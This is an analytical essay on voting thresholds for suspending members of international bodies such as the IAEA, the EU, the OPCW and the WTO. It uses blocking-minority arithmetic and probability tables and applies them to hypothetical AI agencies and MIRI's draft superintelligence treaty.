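The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, gives no member a veto over suspensions. Under Article XIX(B) of its statute, the General Conference of all members may suspend a state that has "persistently violated" the statute or an agreement made under it. Suspension requires a recommendation from the 35-member Board of Governors and a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

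There is no record of a suspension under this rule. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Board recommended that the General Conference consider suspending Israel, but a 1982 proposal to suspend it fell short of two thirds. Israel's opponents then won a vote to reject its credentials, 41 to 39, and the United States walked out. A two-thirds threshold is evidently high enough to protect a state with many supporters.

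In 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa, which had a secret weapons programme and refused full inspections. Just before the General Conference was due to vote, South Africa's president, P. W. Botha, said that his government was ready to discuss joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Conference put off its decision, and South Africa joined the treaty in 1991. The leadership in Pretoria and the war in Angola, among other things, had changed by then, so the threat of suspension can be only part of the reason. But the timing of Botha's offer suggests that a country can be moved to make a concession before the vote if its suspension might actually pass. The EU could hardly expect such a concession while Hungary was promising a veto.

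Since then, the IAEA has been more cautious with states suspected of building weapons. In June 1994 its Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, a milder penalty than suspension, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005 and again in June 2025, but did not recommend suspension either time.

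## How many protecting states each voting rule can withstand

Two numbers determine how many protecting states it takes to stop a suspension. If a club has n members and the target has no vote, n − 1 members vote. If q of them must vote in favour, the suspension fails as soon as fewer than q are willing, so the blocking minority is:

(n − 1) − q + 1 = n − q

The rule can withstand one fewer protecting state than that. If the threshold is a fraction, q is that fraction of the n − 1 voters, rounded up.

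| Rule | Votes needed, 27 members | Blocking minority | Votes needed, 10 members | Blocking minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | 26 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Four fifths | 21 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 72% of states | 19 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 18 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Simple majority | 14 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

With 27 members, moving from unanimity to four fifths raises the blocking minority from one state to six. With ten members, it rises only from one to two, so a four-fifths rule is nearly as fragile as unanimity. Rounding is part of the reason, because four fifths of nine votes rounds up to eight, which is 89%. If an eleventh member joined, eight votes would still be enough, and the blocking minority would rise to three.

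The formula also gives the smallest pact that makes mutual shielding work. Each state in a pact of k states has k − 1 protectors, so the pact needs one more state than the blocking minority. Under unanimity, two states are enough in a club of any size. Under a four-fifths rule, a pact needs seven states in a club of 27, but only three in a club of ten.

### Abstentions, weighted votes and a second target

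The table treats an abstention as a failure to vote in favour. If only yes and no votes count, a two-thirds rule requires at least two yes votes for every protecting state that votes no, and a four-fifths rule requires at least four.

Leaving abstentions out of the count helps supporters when many governments are hesitant. The 15 governments in or close to the "Rule of Law Friends" in 2022 were three short of two thirds of 26. Had abstentions not counted, they could have won with 15 votes, provided at least four of the other 11 abstained. But under this rule, abstentions reduce the number of no votes needed to block. If ten of the 26 abstained, six no votes would stop a two-thirds decision instead of nine. A club that leaves abstentions out also needs a minimum number of yes votes, or a handful of states could suspend a member while the rest abstained.

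Under unanimity, ignoring abstentions helps only when hesitant states abstain instead of voting no. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) reports strong support for unanimity with "constructive abstention", which lets a member stand aside without blocking a decision. The EU already follows this rule when it decides whether a member has committed a breach, but one protecting state can still block the finding by voting no.

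With weighted votes, the blocking minority depends on which states object. Suppose that two of the nine voters in a club of ten hold 25% of the votes each, and the other seven share the remaining half equally. If suspension requires two thirds of the weighted votes, opponents can block it with more than a third. The two large states can do this together, as can one large state with two small ones, or five small states. A single state with more than a third of the weighted votes would have a veto. If the rule also required two thirds of the states, any four could block by number and the two large ones could still block by weight, so a double test gives the target more ways to escape than either test alone.

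With 27 members, taking away a second target's vote leaves 25 voters, and the blocking minorities are still 1, 6, 8, 9 and 13. But the excluded ally can no longer be one of the blockers, so under a four-fifths rule the target would need six other protectors instead of the ally and five more.

In a club of ten with a two-thirds rule, excluding the accused member's ally from the vote achieves nothing. Suspension requires six votes out of nine with the ally included and six out of eight without it, and the ally would not have voted for suspension anyway. Excluding the ally helps only if it lowers the number of votes needed, as it does when the other members must be unanimous.

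### A 5% chance for each state

Unanimity is fragile even if each government is unlikely to protect the target. If each of 26 voting governments independently has a 5% chance of protecting it, the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 26, or about 26%. For that chance to reach 90%, each government's chance of protecting the target would have to fall to about 0.4%.

A four-fifths vote succeeds with five or fewer protectors. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k protectors as C(26, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(26 − k), where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of 26. Adding the results for zero to five protectors gives a 99.8% chance that the vote succeeds.

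| Each state's chance of protecting the target | Unanimity succeeds | Four fifths succeeds | Two thirds succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 26% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 6% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 58% | 94% |

In a club of ten, where nine states vote and each has the same 5% chance of objecting, a unanimous vote succeeds 63% of the time and a four-fifths vote 93%. Unanimity succeeds more often in a smaller club because fewer states can object, but a four-fifths vote succeeds less often because two objectors are enough to block it.

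### When protectors come in blocs

The figures above assume that governments decide independently, but they share regions, party families and trading partners, and they watch one another. In 2018, for instance, all three Baltic governments signalled that they would oppose a finding against Poland.

Suppose six of the 26 voters always act together, with a 5% chance of protecting the target, while the other 20 each decide independently with the same chance. The expected number of protectors is still 1.3, but the results change.

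| How the 26 states behave | Unanimity succeeds | Four fifths succeeds | Two thirds succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independently | 26% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Six together, 20 independently | 34% | 95% | 99.6% |
| All together | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Blocs make suspension more likely under unanimity, because a single veto is enough to block a case, and fewer cases are blocked when vetoes fall together. They make a four-fifths rule much less reliable. A bloc of six raises its failure rate from about one in 660 to one in 20, because six states are exactly enough to block. A two-thirds rule is much less affected, since the bloc would need three more states to block a suspension.

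A club should therefore base its threshold on the size of its largest likely bloc rather than on the average number of members who might object. If the blocking minority is no larger than that bloc, the bloc can prevent a suspension without other votes. Making the blocking minority two or three states larger than the bloc makes a suspension much harder to block.

Governments may also vote the same way because they have all read the same weak evidence. If they refuse to suspend a member for that reason, the rule has worked as intended.

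### Suspending the wrong member

A threshold low enough to overcome protectors can also let members suspend a state that has done nothing wrong. The 20% row of the probability table also applies to an innocent but unpopular state that each other member has a 20% chance of defending. A unanimity rule would save that state in 99.7% of cases, but the others would suspend it in 58% of cases under a four-fifths rule and 94% under a two-thirds rule.

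The danger is much smaller if governments are more willing to defend an innocent member. If each has a 50% chance of defending it, a four-fifths rule leads to its suspension in about one in 800 cases, a two-thirds rule in about one in 26, and a simple majority rule in 42% of cases.

Whether unanimity is better than a four-fifths rule depends on how much more harmful a wrongful suspension is than a missed one. Suppose that guilty and innocent targets are equally common and that each state has a 5% chance of protecting a guilty one. If each state has a 20% chance of defending an innocent one, unanimity is better if a wrongful suspension is at least about 1.3 times as harmful as a missed one. If that chance is 50%, a wrongful suspension would have to be nearly 600 times as harmful. The choice of rule therefore depends heavily on whether governments will defend a member they dislike. The percentages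 here are illustrative.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare voting rules by two costs. "External costs" are the harm a person expects from decisions that others take against their interests. These costs fall as more people must agree, and reach zero when everyone must. "Decision costs" are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. A rational person choosing a constitution would pick the rule that minimizes the sum of the two.

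Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs every member's vote, each member can hold out for most of the benefit, as Hungary could whenever it obtained concessions for lifting a veto. Under a less demanding rule, supporters can turn to another member when one asks too much. Buchanan and Tullock also include in decision costs the value lost when agreements are never reached. In a suspension case, that includes the harm from leaving a real breach unpunished.

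They recommend different rules for different decisions, and they expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away rights that people already hold. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how an owner can use a plot of land. Suspension looks like such a decision because it removes a right the member already has.

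But their argument depends on the threatened person having a vote. External costs fall to zero under unanimity because nobody can be harmed without consenting. A suspension procedure excludes the target, so even unanimity among the rest leaves it unprotected, as Austria was in 2000. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning therefore supports a high threshold for suspension, but gives little reason to prefer 26 votes to 21.

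### When members must carry out the decision themselves

Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, also economists, offer a different defence of unanimity in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). A sovereign state that loses a vote may refuse to comply, a possibility that most theories of voting leave out. A voting rule therefore works only if the losers would rather comply than break with the organisation.

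In a 2003 working paper, Maggi and Morelli model a club whose members repeatedly vote on whether to act together. The action works only if all members take part. Each member that favours it gains G, and each member that opposes it but takes part anyway loses L. If an outside authority could enforce decisions, the best rule would be to act whenever total gains outweighed total losses, which requires a share of at least L / (L + G) in favour. That share is two thirds if opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, and four fifths if they lose four times as much.

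Without an enforcer, an outvoted member can save L by refusing to take part, at the price of losing all future cooperation. Let U be the average value of the club to a member in each period, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much members value the next period compared with this one. An outvoted member complies only if:

L ≤ δU / (1 − δ)

If L is 2 and U is 0.25, for example, δ must be at least 8/9. Below that, members would ignore majority decisions they disliked, and unanimity becomes the best available rule because it never requires a member to act against its own interest. Raising the threshold to anything short of unanimity doesn't help, because a member outvoted nine to one is just as tempted to refuse as one outvoted six to four.

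Members comply more readily with majority decisions if their governments are stable and the club makes decisions often, because both raise δ, the weight members give to the future. Majority voting is also easier to sustain among members with similar preferences, since they expect to gain more from future cooperation. At intermediate values of δ, it is best to require unanimity for high-stakes questions, such as suspension, and a majority for technical ones.

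Whether the result applies depends on what the suspension requires of the other members. Removing a vote requires almost nothing of them, because the chair stops counting it. A protecting state that loses the ballot has no task it can refuse, so this defence of unanimity is weak. The defence is stronger when the penalty depends on each member's cooperation, as with the restrictions on chemical transfers that OPCW members adopted against Syria in 2023. An outvoted ally could keep supplying the target and defeat much of the penalty's purpose.

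Even if every other member votes for suspension, the target may still leave or refuse to obey. In the model, unanimity works because every member has agreed, including those that bear the cost, but a target never agrees to its own suspension. It will stay and obey only if membership without a vote is still better than leaving, which is more likely in the EU than in a looser organisation. Maggi and Morelli expect that if some members have much less to lose from a break-up, the best rule might give a veto only to those members.

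### Reversed voting and automatic triggers

A club can also keep its threshold but switch to reversed voting, in which a penalty takes effect unless a set majority rejects it. The protecting states then need q votes to stop it instead of n − q. In a club of 27, that number rises from eight to 19 under a 72% rule, and from one to 26 under unanimity. Abstentions, which help the target when a penalty needs the votes of a set share of all members, now make the penalty more likely to take effect.

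The EU uses this method to enforce its limits on budget deficits. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), once the Council decides that a euro country has not taken effective action to correct its deficit, the Commission must within 20 days recommend a fine of 0.2% of the country's GDP. The fine counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, expected this voting rule to strengthen enforcement, because a qualified majority is always hard to assemble, so the default is the most likely outcome. It also warned that near-automatic penalties could cause a major conflict.

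By 2021 the EU had not fined any member state for breaking its budget recommendations. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, used 22 interviews with Commission and national officials to examine three occasions when it could have. In 2013 the Council found that Belgium had not taken effective action, but the Commission recommended no fine. In 2015 the Commission avoided making that finding about France. In 2016 it reached the penalty stage with Spain and Portugal, then proposed cancelling the fines. Sacher concludes that the Commission thought punishment inappropriate and read the rules flexibly to avoid it.

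Reversed voting shifted power from reluctant ministers to a Commission that was also reluctant. It also applies only after someone has found a breach. If the EU used it for the suspension decision under Article 7 but left the rule for finding a breach unchanged, a single government could still block the finding and therefore the suspension.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further. Its members set up a dispute panel unless every member present objects, explains METI, Japan's economy and trade ministry. The same rule applies to adopting a panel's report and authorising trade retaliation. Since the state that requested the panel would also have to object, the opposing state cannot block the panel, however many allies it has. It can delay the panel by one meeting, as the United States did on 24 November 2026 when Brazil first requested a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's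 *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

At the same meeting, a proposal to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal, failed for the 102nd time. It had the support of 132 members, but the United States opposed it. Appointments still need ordinary consensus, the default under the WTO's dispute rules. A single state therefore cannot block a panel but can keep the Appellate Body empty. A protecting state will look for a step that reversed voting doesn't cover.

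An automatic trigger, like the one five governments suggested for new EU members in June 2026, removes the vote. Members agree in advance that an event, such as a missed deadline or a refused inspection, will suspend a member's rights. The OPCW took a partial step towards this in 2020, when its Executive Council agreed in advance to recommend action if Syria missed its deadline. The method works best when the event is easy to verify. Otherwise it depends on whoever has to judge the event, and the Belgian case shows that even a duty to act within 20 days may not lead to action.

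Both devices increase the danger of a wrongful suspension. In the example where each of 26 governments has an even chance of defending an innocent member, reversed voting with a 72% threshold would suspend that member more than 98% of the time, because 19 governments would have to object to stop it. A club that makes suspension this hard to stop needs a very reliable finding first.

### Leaving the finding to a court or technical body

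A club can obtain such a finding from inspectors, or from judges as the European Parliament proposed for Article 7 in 2023, and let governments vote only on the penalty. Suppose a court is wrong one time in ten, whether the target is guilty or innocent, and a two-thirds vote follows. A two-thirds vote alone suspended the unpopular innocent state in the earlier example 94% of the time. With the court, that figure cannot exceed 10%, even if governments always vote to suspend a state the court finds guilty. A guilty state whose fellow members each have a 5% chance of protecting it would be suspended about 90% of the time, compared with 26% under unanimity.

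The court adds a second way for a real case to fail, but in this example it blocks far fewer real cases than the veto does. The result depends on the court's mistakes being independent of political pressure. If the court condemned unpopular states more readily, the 10% figure would be too low.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that delegating decisions to one person saves the most bargaining but leaves everyone else exposed to that person's choices. A court with several judges reduces this risk, and so does a separate vote on the penalty.

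Governments also have to appoint the judges or inspectors. If appointments need unanimity, a state that expects to become a target can keep posts empty long before anyone brings a case, as the United States has done at the WTO. Letting judges and inspectors stay until their successors take office would prevent this.

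## Voting rules for suspending a member of an AI agency

One international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), already has a founding treaty. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The United States is not among the founders named in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to do so, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

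Xinhua's reports describe WAICO's legal status and aims, but not how its members vote or whether they can suspend one another. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These do not include inspecting members, so WAICO would have little reason to suspend them, and the question of suspension is less urgent. If WAICO took on inspections later, it would have to agree on a suspension rule after every member it might suspend had already joined.

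Researchers have proposed stricter agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty of its own. Its summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, describes an international network of AI safety institutes that would audit models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would not need to vote on a pause, although they would presumably choose the people who order it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models.

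### A draft treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. It limits the number of arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, in a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

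An Executive Council governs the agreement, starting with the United States and China, and can add other members. Every "proactive" decision requires consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can investigate and decide whether the suspected state has broken the agreement. It can then order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states act against it.

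Suspension of voting rights is not on this list, and the articles on the Council and on disputes do not take away an accused member's vote. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself or an ally. Under Article 7, Hungary could not block a finding against itself.

Taking away the accused member's vote would not help much while the Council has only two members. If China were accused, the United States would decide alone, and China would not accept the decision as a verdict. A suspension rule needs enough other members that the decision does not rest on one rival's opinion of another.

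In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute procedure partly on Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW used to suspend Syria, but they left out the power to suspend. They also made inspections easier to block. Under Article IX of the convention, one state can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The accuser and the accused take no part in that decision. The MIRI draft requires consensus to approve an inspection, so a state protecting the accused could stop a case before inspectors had found anything.

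If the Council is deadlocked, the draft lets individual states take "Protective Actions". When there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may respond with measures including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These measures are a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards by consensus, so a Council member that attacked another country without good reason could veto the finding against itself. A veto on a breach finding could be much more dangerous here than in the EU, where governments responded to deadlock by holding more hearings.

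### Ten members and one undeclared training run

In a hypothetical agency with ten members (the United States, China and eight others), inspectors report that one of the eight has carried out a large training run without declaring it. Two members are close allies of the accused state and will vote against suspending it. The accused state has no vote, so the result depends on the other seven.

The last two columns of the table show how often a suspension would pass if each of those seven independently had a 10% or 20% chance of withholding its support, including by abstaining.

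| Rule | Yes votes needed | What it takes to pass | 10% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | 9 of 9 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |
| Four fifths | 8 of 9 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds | 6 of 9 | Six of the seven | 85% | 58% |
| Two thirds, with a US and Chinese veto, neither being an ally | 6 of 9 | Six of the seven, including both powers | 74% | 47% |
| Two thirds, with a US and Chinese veto, one being an ally | 6 of 9 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |

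In an agency this small, two determined allies can block a suspension under a four-fifths rule just as they can under unanimity. Adopting the EU's four-fifths threshold for a risk finding, even as a moderate compromise, would therefore protect this accused state completely.

Two thirds is the first of these rules that can work, but the vote fails if more than one of the seven withholds support. Past votes suggest that more than one would. About a third fewer governments voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council than had voted to deplore its invasion of Ukraine. If each of the seven had a similar one-in-three chance of dropping out, a two-thirds vote would succeed only 26% of the time.

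Changing how abstentions count could fix much of this. If the agency counted only yes and no votes and also required at least five yes votes, a majority of the nine, two of the seven could abstain without stopping the suspension. If hesitant members always abstained instead of voting no, the chance of success would rise from 26% to 57%.

Whether the accused state can vote also matters. Syria had a vote at the OPCW in 2021, but it made no difference among so many members. In the ten-member agency, letting the accused vote would raise the requirement to seven yes votes, so all seven uncommitted members would have to agree.

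A great-power veto matters most when the accused state is allied with a great power. If China is one of the two allies, it can block the suspension alone, as Russia and the other permanent members can in the UN Security Council. The veto then protects China's allies as well as China, which would give a smaller state that expects to break the rules good reason to become an ally.

A veto protects an accused great power only if that power can use it in its own case. If China lost its vote and veto when accused, the United States would still have a veto but would be unlikely to use it to save China. Both governments would foresee this, so a state that insists on a veto will probably insist on keeping it when accused, just as permanent members of the UN Security Council keep theirs under the UN Charter. The agency could then never suspend the United States or China, the two members whose training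 runs matter most.

The United States and China might not need a formal veto. In an agency of ten, four votes would be enough to block a two-thirds decision by the other nine members to suspend one of them. If each power had four dependable allies, neither could be suspended. The choice of members would then matter more than the threshold, and negotiators who want suspension to be possible would need to include several members that depend on neither power.

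### Letting the inspectors' finding stand

In the example, the inspectors have already reported the run. The agency could treat their report as final unless two thirds of the nine voting members reject it, and attach a penalty to it automatically. To reject the report, the accused state's allies would need four of the other seven members to join them. If each of the seven had a 20% chance of joining, the finding would stand 97% of the time, whereas an ordinary two-thirds vote to suspend would pass 58% of the time.

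Reversed voting would put an innocent state in more danger. If inspectors wrongly accused a state, and each of the seven had an even chance of defending it, an ordinary two-thirds vote would suspend it about 6% of the time, compared with 50% under reversed voting. That risk may be acceptable if the inspectors rarely make mistakes and the penalty is light and temporary, but it would be hard to accept if the finding could lead to the destruction of a country's data centres.

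The MIRI draft contains a possible compromise, though it serves a different purpose there. The head of the technical body can tighten some of the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and any Council member can veto approval. An agency could use the same method to order an emergency halt to training. But if the halt also needed approval after 30 days, an ally of the accused state could end it with a veto. The halt should instead continue until inspectors confirm compliance or a set majority votes to lift it.

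States shielding a member could also interfere elsewhere. The draft requires the inspected state to approve the members of an inspection team, and the Council appoints the technical body's head by consensus and can recall that person. If a finding is hard to overturn, governments have a stronger reason to control who makes it. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which could help if a state had to choose from them within hours and could not reject everyone.

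### Excluding allies under investigation

Another way to weaken mutual shielding is to take away the votes of members that are themselves under investigation. The next table shows how many of the seven uncommitted members would have to vote yes.

| Rule | Both allies vote | One ally excluded | Both allies excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | 7 of 7 |
| Four fifths | Cannot pass | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
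| Two thirds | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Under a two-thirds rule, excluding allies helps only if both are excluded, and then it allows for just one more hesitant member. Under the stricter rules, a suspension would still need almost complete agreement among the remaining members. Lowering the threshold from four fifths to two thirds helps more than excluding one ally, and it doesn't require a case against that ally.

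Exclusion would also be easier to abuse than in the EU. The Commission or the Parliament had to prepare a long public case before opening an Article 7 procedure, and did so twice in more than two decades. An AI agency might investigate its members all the time. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a state lost its vote each time it was inspected, the United States and China could keep each other from voting permanently, and a group of members could request inspections shortly before an important ballot.

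An agency that wants such a rule should therefore exclude a member from the vote only after inspectors have found a breach by that member. In the example, this would help if the three states had hidden training runs together, perhaps by sharing chips. It would not help against an ally that had followed the rules and voted out of friendship, as Slovakia could have done for Hungary.

### Cutting benefits before votes

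Members of an agency may value their votes less than what the agency provides. Scher and colleagues expect access to AI infrastructure to be one reason states join, and under their draft only parties may own or operate chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. An agency could respond to a member's breach by first withdrawing some of this access, and suspend the member's vote only if the breach continued.

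This order has advantages for hesitant members, because restricting a country's supply of new chips for three months is a smaller step than suspending its vote and is easier to undo. The restriction also puts pressure on the activity that caused the problem, since a shortage of chips may force the state to slow its training. The state could continue training without a vote, and losing votes at the OPCW did not make Syria comply.

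But an outvoted ally that makes chips or rents out data centres could keep supplying the accused state. A majority decision to cut benefits therefore works only if the main suppliers are in the majority or the agency itself controls the benefits.

Scher and colleagues mention a technical solution in which manufacturers build locks into new AI chips, so that the chips stop working unless several parties regularly renew their licences. A friendly government could not then keep the accused state's locked chips running by itself. But any party whose approval is necessary could shut down another member's chips by refusing to renew, without proving a breach. An agency could prevent any one country from either blocking or imposing a penalty by letting licences renew automatically unless inspectors found a breach or a set majority voted to stop them.

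Hungary's case also shows a weakness in cutting benefits first, because a government that keeps its veto can use it to bargain for the money back. A member of an AI agency could do the same if the agency needed its consent to pass a budget, appoint a director or tighten a training limit. Cutting benefits first works better when the member cannot block such decisions.

### A breach that takes a week

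The EU's experience is a poor guide to how quickly an AI agency would have to act, because a training run may finish before diplomats have agreed to meet. Article 7 cases ran for years, but damage to courts also builds up over years, and a later government can repair some of it.

The MIRI draft estimates that a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia AI chips. At the same rate, 1,600 H100s could do a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's legal maximum, in about a week. Sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 1,600 would have cost about $50 million, which most governments could afford. Suspending a state after such a run would not take away the resulting model, which the state could copy and hide.

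The draft's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. A complaint that went through each step would still take about six days to get inspectors inside, even if the Council decided instantly. A state with good evidence can ask for an inspection immediately, but the Council would have to agree unanimously.

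A state can shield an ally more easily when the decision is urgent. Orbán had to be willing to veto a finding for as long as Poland was under procedure. An ally of a state that is training a dangerous model needs only to delay a decision for a week or two, perhaps by asking for more evidence or more time to consult its capital. Even the OPCW's procedure, which worked in the end, took nine months from the ultimatum to the suspension of Syria. The Council of Europe suspended Russia in one day, but it did not need inspectors to establish that Russia had invaded Ukraine.

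An agency therefore needs separate procedures for stopping a run and suspending a member. The MIRI draft partly provides this, because its technical body can order a pause in a training run it is monitoring, subject to a veto by any Council member. The draft also requires a member that discovers an illegal run in its own territory to report and halt it. Inspectors should also be able to order a halt to an undeclared run without waiting for governments. Members could then take several weeks to decide on suspension, giving the accused state time to answer the charge.

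### When the suspended member can leave

An AI agency might have no leverage over a leading AI power comparable to the EU's single market and funds. Such a state could leave, as North Korea left the IAEA and Russia left the Human Rights Council. It would keep its engineers and data centres and could continue developing AI without inspectors.

The withdrawal terms in the MIRI draft are meant to discourage states from leaving. A state must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other parties may still take Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues concede that creating barriers to withdrawal is difficult in practice. They cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. They also suggest placing important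 AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew.

In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter states outside it. This is a good answer if the accused state is one of the eight smaller members in the example, because that state depends on imported chips or rented computers, and the United States and China can both cut it off. It is much weaker if the accused is one of those two, because the coalition would lose part of the control it needs to deter outsiders, and the departing power might offer chips to other states.

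The remaining members would also have to decide whether to keep observing the limits. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China left after a suspension, the United States would have to weigh a similar risk and might not keep its own commitment for long. The agency could also lose funding, because under the draft Council members pay its whole regular budget. A Council that started with two members could lose one of its two contributors.

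Suspending a leading power's vote is therefore probably the wrong first penalty. It humiliates the government without stopping the training, and could end the inspections that everyone else relies on. If the agency does suspend such a member, it should leave the member's obligations in force, as Article 7 and the Chemical Weapons Convention do, because a power that has lost its vote but still admits inspectors is much less dangerous than one that has left the agency. The agency should also state exactly what would restore the member's vote.

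### Measuring a breach

An AI agency would have one clear advantage over the EU, because its members would have less room to disagree about whether a rule had been broken. Governments could always dispute whether a country had breached the broad values that Article 7 protects, but it is harder to dispute whether a computer cluster carried out more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to prevent some of these disputes, citing the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

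A numerical limit does not prevent all disputes. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and experts disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from seismic signals. An AI agency would have similar disputes. Inspectors might find chips and electricity records but no complete log of what the chips had done. The accused state might say that the chips were running existing models for customers, which the draft allows, or that it had split the work into several smaller runs.

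The number is also just a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training it. A state could exceed the limit with a harmless medical system, or stay below it with a dangerous model trained using better methods. Their draft presumes that anyone conducting an unauthorised run above the limits is trying to build superintelligence. That makes a breach easier to establish, but other members may hesitate to punish a state for a medical system as though it threatened human survival.

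The limits will need regular revision, which gives states another chance to shield an ally. According to the draft, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued for three years, a run at the old limit could achieve what would have taken about 27 times as much computation when the members set it. A state that could not dispute an inspector's count could still keep its ally's run legal by vetoing a tighter limit.

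Governments can decline to vote for a penalty even when the facts are undisputed. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach but did not recommend suspending it. Measurement helps much more if the treaty attaches a consequence to the finding than if members can accept the inspectors' report and then vote according to their alliances.

### The price of getting large states to join

The United States and China may refuse to join an agency that can suspend them by a two-thirds vote. Scher and colleagues expect militarily and economically powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economic interests, which is why they designed the Council around the two leading AI powers. An agreement without either would leave a large part of the world's most advanced AI development uninspected. If both will join only with a veto, an agency that can never suspend them may still be worth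 having, because it can inspect them and share what it learns.

These states also have legitimate fears. Rivals could use a suspension to slow their industry or weaken their armed forces, and inspectors will work close to commercial and military secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a finding can lead to a recommendation that other states take Protective Actions, which may include military strikes. A government is unlikely to let a majority made up of its rivals and their allies make that decision, and it would be right to demand a very high threshold for it.

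But a treaty could set a high threshold for force and lower ones for other decisions. Scher and colleagues defend consensus partly because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. That is a good reason to require consensus for loosening a limit, but not for enforcing one. The treaty could give the United States and China a veto over any loosening of the limits, over military action and perhaps over the suspension of their own votes. In return, they would give up any veto over inspections, factual findings and emergency halts. Each would have a selfish reason to accept, because it could not otherwise be sure of getting inspectors into the other's data centres.

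The two powers might still refuse. If they did, the agency should let each power use its veto only in its own case, so that neither could protect its allies. This would be unfair to the other eight members, which could lose their votes while the two largest could not. But the agency could still act in the ten-member example, where the accused is a smaller state and a friendly power's veto would otherwise end the case.

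Members have to settle these terms before they join, because under the MIRI draft only a consensus of the Council can amend the agreement. Every Council member could later veto the loss of its own veto, as every EU government can under Article 48 TEU. Adding members to the Council would make this worse, because each new member would also get a veto. If the Council grew from two members to ten under the original rule, any of the ten, including the accused, could block a finding.

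Settling the voting rule early is easier with smaller states than with the great powers. Montenegro has to accept the EU's terms or stay out, but an AI agency would need the United States and China more than either needed the agency. The founders may have their best chance to get both to agree on a rule before anyone knows which state will be accused first, because each power can still imagine being the accuser.

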